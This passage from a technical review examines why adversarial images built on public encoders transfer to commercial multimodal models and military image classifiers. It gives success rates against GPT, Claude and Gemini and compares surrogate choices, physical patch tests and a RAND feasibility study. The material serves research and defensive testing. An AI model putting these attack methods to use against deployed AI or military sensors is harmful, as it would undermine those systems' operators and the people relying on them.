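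If this is right, Gupta and colleagues' account applies to attacks computed through a projector, but not to altered images in general.

### Three possible reasons for the transfer

The attacks may transfer because the commercial models and the public encoders learned the same patterns from the same kinds of web images. If so, an encoder trained on images from elsewhere should produce weaker attacks, even if its design matches the target model's.

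The second is *related encoders*. A commercial model's encoder may have started from a public encoder's weights, as the satellite classifiers did, or may follow a similar design. In that case, success should depend heavily on the choice of surrogate and change suddenly when a developer replaces its encoder.

The third is *general convergence*. Gupta and colleagues cite research arguing that large models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If so, attacks should transfer better to newer and larger models, even ones that share little data or design with the surrogates. Gupta and colleagues suggest that one attack might eventually work on many models, even on kinds of data they weren't trained on.

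Two models could converge without using the same internal numbers. Gupta and colleagues also measured CKA, which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to each other and ignores any rotation. Independently developed language models scored between about 0.4 and 0.99, although their activations pointed in almost unrelated directions. An attack on pixels mainly needs this kind of agreement, because it has to make one picture look like another to the victim model, whatever numbers that model uses to represent them.

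### Evidence from successive generations

The original M-Attack has now faced several generations of commercial models at 16/255, with the same 0.3 threshold and 100 pairs.

| Family | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o: 95% | GPT-5: 98% | GPT-6 Astra: 40% |
| Claude | 3.5 Sonnet: 29% | 3.7 Sonnet: 37% | Sonnet 5.5: 85% |
| Gemini | 2.0 Flash: 78% | – | 3.8 Flash: 88% |

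Claude and Gemini became easier to fool, as expected from convergence, but GPT became much harder. The language model that scored the captions changed between the tests, so the rows are less comparable, but the same one scored both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sudden changes fit the second explanation better. They could also come from new ways of resizing pictures or from training against such attacks, and the developers haven't disclosed enough to tell.

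### Evidence from encoders trained on different data

Zhao and colleagues' tests for choosing surrogates come closest to separating the explanations. The pool included OpenAI's CLIP encoders and others of the same design trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. All are vision transformers, but their patch sizes differ. The table shows how often attacks built on two encoders with the same patch size succeeded against three closed models.

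| Surrogates | Patch width | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders | 32 pixels | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 16 pixels | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 14 pixels | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 14 pixels | 91% | 5% | 81% |

Patch width made a difference of more than 50 points on Claude 3.7. Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 at the same patch width, which changes both the training pictures and the training method, made little difference on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. This suggests that similar design can matter more than similar training pictures. But it doesn't rule out similar training pictures as an explanation, because DINOv2 also learned from web pictures.

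The same researchers used 1,000 pictures to measure how well a change computed on one encoder transferred to another. Four of the encoders allow a comparison of training collection and design, because the OpenAI and LAION versions each come with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches. The next table averages their scores, where higher means better transfer.

| What the surrogate and victim encoders share | Average score |
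|---|---|
| Patch width but not training collection | 0.54 |
| Training collection but not patch width | 0.47 |
| Neither | 0.43 |
| DINOv2 surrogate (neither, and a different training method) | 0.32 |

Training on the same collection raised the score by 0.04, and using the same patch width raised it by 0.11. Each of the first three rows averages only four pairs, and there is no baseline score for unaltered pictures. The two collections are also related, because LAION's makers used CLIP to decide which captioned pictures to keep. An attacker whose training pictures had nothing to do with the web might therefore lose much more than 0.04.

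Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of encoders with a single perturbation meant to work on any picture. They computed it on surrogates from a pool of 64 public CLIP encoders, choosing those it had not yet fooled. At 12/255, the perturbation removed 75.6% of the accuracy of nine other CLIP encoders, averaged over eight data sets, while a perturbation made on one surrogate removed 48.4%. It also cut the captioning scores of four open multimodal models by 29% to 64% on one standard set of photographs. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) later reported that a single perturbation could steer commercial models towards a chosen target.

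Several groups trained the nine victim models on various web collections, so the attack did not need surrogates with the same weights. It may still have benefited from shared data. The surrogates that Huang and colleagues' method chose most often included an encoder trained on the MetaCLIP collection, and one victim came from the same project. Architecture also mattered, since convolutional surrogates did poorly against vision transformers, while vision transformer surrogates worked against convolutional victims.

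None of these studies trains encoders of the same design on collections with no common source. A researcher could train the same vision transformer on web pictures, on other web pictures with a new seed, and on a private archive that was never online, with captions in the same style for all three. Attacks from all three on the same closed models would show how much the web itself contributes to their success. Running them on an open multimodal model with a known encoder would show how much a shared encoder adds.

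Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on CLIP encoders trained on remote sensing data look like remote sensing images, whereas those from general encoders often look like buildings mixed with nonsense text. The training images clearly shape the perturbation, but a perturbation's appearance doesn't indicate how well it would transfer to a model trained on other images.

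## Military image analysis: what outsiders can know about the training data

Outsiders rarely know which pictures a military image classifier was trained on, but they can download two large collections of satellite pictures that US defence and intelligence agencies helped to create. These give some idea of what such a classifier might be given. Outsiders can't edit the picture files, so they would have to alter the scene itself. Published outdoor tests have given conflicting results on how well that works.

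### Two public collections with official backing

*xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset for training detectors, models that find objects in a large picture and draw a labelled box around each one. Some of the team worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the US government, and others for DIUx, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. *Functional Map of the World* (fMoW; Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset for recognising what a place is used for. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, supported that work under contract.

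| | xView | fMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | WorldView-3 | QuickBird-2, GeoEye-1, WorldView-2, WorldView-3 |
| Width of one pixel on the ground | 0.3 m | Varies; recorded for each picture |
| Size | Over 1 million labelled objects in 1,400 km² | 1,047,691 pictures |
| Places | Ports, airfields, mines, towns and countryside on several continents | 207 countries and territories |
| Classes | 60 | 63 |

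xView's classes include cargo planes, helicopters, oil tankers and aircraft hangars, but no tanks, warships or missile launchers. fMoW comes closer to an intelligence analyst's interests, with classes such as "military facility", "border checkpoint" and "space facility". Its coverage is very uneven. It has 18,750 picture sequences (sets of pictures of one place over time) from the United States, 371 from North Korea, 35 from Afghanistan and 3 from Israel.

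DigitalGlobe supplied the pictures for both fMoW and xView, but the collectors selected them differently. fMoW's collectors threw out about 30% of their candidate pictures as too cloudy, while xView's sometimes chose pictures to vary the snow and cloud. An outsider who trained on one collection would therefore not have the training distribution of the other.

Outsiders can get trained models as well as images. Christie and colleagues released their trained networks, which had started from public ImageNet weights. Researchers still use xView as a benchmark, for example in *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025).

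### What the public collections leave out

Neither paper describes a model in military use. Such a model might have been trained on xView, on quite different images or on a mixture. Each detail that outsiders can't see is a different way in which their surrogate may not match the victim model.

| What an outsider can't see | What surrogate and victim may no longer share |
|---|---|
| Classified pictures | The same examples, and the training distribution if the sensors, places or resolution differ |
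| Radar pictures | The training distribution, because radar measures something else |
| Analysts' labels | The labelling part of the training distribution |
| The class list | The label space |
| Updates to the model | The same weights and, over time, the same examples |
| Preprocessing | The numbers that each model receives for the same scene |

The largest gap is in radar imagery. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from reflected radio pulses, so it works at night and through vegetation. A surrogate trained on colour photographs would learn little about it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research organisation RAND, points to one public alternative, the Air Force Research Laboratory's MSTAR set. Academic networks classify its ten kinds of military vehicle with over 99% accuracy,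 but every vehicle is already centred and cropped. Researchers mostly treat radar pictures as greyscale photographs. If military developers do the same, they may also start from the same public networks, and a surrogate could then share weights with the target model even without sharing its training data.

Labelling rules differ in less obvious ways. xView's labellers ignored objects less than about 20% visible and used a general class such as "truck" when they couldn't tell the exact type, but military analysts may follow other rules. The class list matters too. In the split-ImageNet tests, having the victim's labels helped a targeted attack more than having its pictures.

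Preprocessing can change a model a lot even when the data stay the same. Lam and colleagues cut xView's pictures into tiles 300 pixels wide and trained a detector that scored 0.15 for mean average precision (mAP), a measure from 0 to 1 of how well it finds and labels objects. Adding tiles of 400 and 500 pixels raised the score to 0.26, and the score for construction sites rose from 0.02 to 0.17. An outsider with every xView picture would still have to guess choices like these.

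A fielded model may also use more than pixels. Christie and colleagues trained one network only on each picture's metadata, such as the place, the time and the angle of the sun. For military facilities it reached an F1 score of 0.43, compared with 0.51 for a network trained only on the pictures and 0.60 for one trained on both. An attacker who changes what a picture shows leaves the metadata unchanged.

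### From the image file to the ground

The attacks on satellite classifiers described earlier need access to the picture file. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out that someone with access to a military network could do far more damage than by adding noise to pictures. An outsider without that access has to change something the camera will see. Mei and colleagues explain that slight changes spread over a whole picture mostly fail here because imaging devices don't register them.

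Researchers therefore study the *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern that can look like anything but covers only a limited area. A printer has to reproduce its colours, and then sunlight, shade and haze alter them. The aircraft or satellite records the patch from an angle the attacker doesn't control and in a limited number of pixels.

Hartnett and colleagues designed one patch as a square of 160 by 160 pixels on xView images, where it would cover 48 by 48 metres of ground. They printed it about 1.2 metres wide, roughly a fortieth of that width. A satellite with xView's resolution would record the print as about 4 by 4 pixels, too few to hold the original pattern.

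### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, ran one of the first outdoor tests. They trained a detector on aerial pictures of cars, then designed patches for car roofs and strips for the ground around a car. They filmed a side street from 40 metres up a building and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how much the patches lowered the detector's *objectness score*, its confidence that a box contains an object. For the digital columns, the researchers pasted the patches into image files.

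| Scene and position | Digital, optimised pattern | Digital, random pattern | Printed, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 71% | 29% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, around the car | 81% | 22% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 51% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The printed strips did much worse than the digital ones. The roof patches held up well on the side street but varied a lot between cars in the car park. A lower score doesn't always hide a car. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a detection, so a car that normally scores 0.9 is still detected after a 25% reduction (0.68) but not after an 80% reduction (0.18).

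The researchers did not film a printed random pattern. In the digital tests, random patterns removed 22% to 51% of the score, so part of the outdoor effect may come from covering the roof or changing the background. Du and colleagues also gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector and designed each patch on pictures of the place where they would use it. The experiment shows that a printed pattern can still work when filmed from these heights, but not that a pattern made on a surrogate would work.

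Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of Du and colleagues' work on a similar detector and reused the outdoor figures. A random roof pattern cut the detector's mAP from 56% to 20%, and an optimised one to 6%. Simulated weather without a patch cut it to 34%.

Both teams conclude that simulating weather while designing a patch doesn't help, but Woo and Lee's table is less clear. Patches designed with simulated weather lowered the objectness score less, but they lowered mAP more in all six comparisons. Since mAP also counts errors in the position and number of boxes, a tester who looked at only one measure could rank the attacks wrongly.

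### RAND's study of military feasibility

Zhang and colleagues imagined a near future in which the US Defense Department uses cameras, radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable enemy asset. The enemy knows that AI systems screen the data and tries to make them miss the asset. The researchers tested each type of sensor separately, then considered whether combining them would expose the attack.

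The camera experiments first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing more about the victim model, a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 73% accuracy. The attacker used FGSM.

| What the attacker knows | Victim's loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weights, training data and architecture | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 63 |
| Architecture only | 58 |
| Training data only | 57 |
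| None of these | 55 |

Without access to the training data, the attack was 5 points less effective when the attacker knew the architecture and 2 points less effective when the attacker didn't. Blurring the attacker's pictures to imitate a different sensor reduced its effectiveness by another 2 points. Zhang and colleagues advise the Defense Department to prioritize protecting its weights and training data, although they concede in a note that such details helped the attacker only slightly in this test.

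The differences may be small because of the data set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that an attacker can easily train a near copy of the victim. The mismatch would be much bigger between a surrogate trained on xView and a victim trained on classified pictures. The report recommends that the department repeat the test on its own models. Its testers can do this because they hold both the public and the private pictures. They could attack a deployed model using one surrogate trained on xView and another trained on private pictures that were not in the model's training data. Comparing the two attacks would show how much protection the secrecy of the data provides.

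Protecting secrecy can also make models less accurate under attack. The researchers considered training several models on separate parts of the data, so that the department could replace one if an enemy stole it. Against an attacker who knew nothing about them, models trained on a third of the data kept only 10% to 12% accuracy, compared with 18% for a model trained on all of it.

### A Jeep in the desert

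In the outdoor test, a drone filmed a Jeep on a property in the Californian desert. It recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from about 120 metres, with printed patches on the vehicle or on the ground. Hartnett and colleagues tried four detectors with the same architecture, all starting from weights trained on everyday photographs. Three were trained further on overhead pictures. The table gives those three detectors' mAP on ordinary test pictures with the larger of two patch sizes pasted in.

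| Overhead training pictures | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| xView | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Aerial pictures of cars | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The researchers could not find a single frame from the outdoor tests in which a patch worked as intended. The prints caused false detections in close-up phone photographs, and digital patches worked when the researchers pasted them into the desert footage, so the failure arose between the print and the drone's camera. The most likely cause was size, since in one digital example shrinking the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size eliminated the effect.

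The RAND report describes a weaker effect in what appears to be the same experiment. The patches made the detectors detect the Jeep as two separate objects at heights up to about 30 metres, but stopped working above that.

Du and colleagues' roof patches still worked at 40 and 60 metres, and the two attacks differed in ways that could explain this. Du and colleagues designed their patches to allow for changes in size, rotation and brightness, while Hartnett and colleagues allowed for changes in size in only one of theirs. Du and colleagues also tried to lower the detector's confidence, while the RAND patches tried to increase its overall error and mostly produced false detections. Hartnett and colleagues describe physical attacks as "entirely ineffective", but they also say that their tests were not comprehensive and their resources were limited, so the description fits their own patches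 better than the whole method.

The desert test also provides almost no evidence about transfer. Hartnett and colleagues ran all four detectors on every frame, so each patch was tested against detectors it had not been designed for, but the patches failed even against the detectors they had been designed for. The xView detector was also a poor test target, with an mAP of 0.05 compared with 0.28 for the winner of the xView competition.

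### Is hiding objects this way worthwhile?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies. These attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to use in the field, and ordinary camouflage or concealment is often cheaper and works better. The researchers estimate that a patch meant to fool a camera from a realistic distance might have to be the size of a football field, which would be too large for a moving vehicle.

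Their audio experiment partly supports the claim about simpler methods. A speaker-recognition system identified 82% of voice clips correctly. An adversarial attack lowered this to 70%, but adding static lowered it to 56%, and slightly reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison is unfair to the adversarial attack, though, because the researchers had designed that attack to fool systems that transcribe speech rather than recognize speakers.

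Simulated radar reflectors on vehicles lowered a detector's mAP from 57% to 32%, and retraining the detector on images with these reflectors raised it back to 56%. An attack may therefore work only until the defender notices it, but an attack that hides something is hard to notice. The report suggests comparing several sensors and image sizes, since one pattern is unlikely to fool them all.

One of the report's calculations overstates the defender's chances. If a patch fooled a detector in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so a detector that misses a vehicle in one will probably miss it in the next. A defender using satellite images may not get a second picture. About a fifth of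 fMoW's sequences contain only one picture, and 95% contain ten or fewer.

The study also excluded decoys that create false detections and changes to files inside a network, so its conclusion doesn't cover either kind of attack. Decoys are worth testing separately because at close range the RAND patches produced false detections more reliably than any other effect.

Later work has not settled the disagreement. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) supports RAND's position, arguing that academic attacks may fail in real situations and that attackers with network access will often find ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system more practical. Woo and Lee still treat patches as a realistic threat, but add no new outdoor evidence.

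The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) advises the US Air Force to add attacks on the AI component to the usual cybersecurity tests. It calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. That is reasonable for attacks on files and attacks that use stolen weights. Cyber defence does much less against a surrogate model that an outsider trains on public pictures, since the outsider doesn't need to enter the network.

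### What defenders lose by disclosure

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a game-theoretic study from November 2025, estimates how much a defender loses by revealing whether a model has been hardened against adversarial examples. The researchers ran nine transfer attacks against ordinary and hardened classifiers. Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and the victim were both hardened or both ordinary. The table gives the victims' error rates on ImageNet under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

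| | Ordinary victim | Hardened victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

A defender who announces the choice should harden the model. The attacker then uses a hardened surrogate, and the error rate is 36.4%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by using an ordinary model 21.5% of the time. Against that mixture, an ordinary surrogate produces an average error rate of

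0.215 × 58.2% + 0.785 × 30.0% = 36.1%

and a hardened surrogate produces the same. Disclosure therefore costs the defender about 0.3 percentage points.

Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and data set, but never by more than about one point. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Secrecy helps so little because the attacker can guess what the defender is hiding. In the ImageNet example, the attacker's best strategy is to assume, about 95% of the time, that the victim is hardened.

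The choice of surrogate matters much more than the announcement. Hardened ImageNet models mislabelled 28.3% of pictures without an attack. The VNI-FGSM attack raised that rate by 1.7 percentage points with an ordinary surrogate and by 8.1 with a hardened one. A developer who tests a hardened model only with ordinary surrogates will therefore underestimate the risk.

The study assumes that the attacker already has the training data, so it does not measure how much revealing that data would help an attacker. Its reason is that training data usually come from public sources, which may not be true for a military model. Attacks on satellite classifiers that used the victim's own pretrained weights suggest that revealing which public network a model started from could also help an attacker far more than revealing that the model has been hardened.
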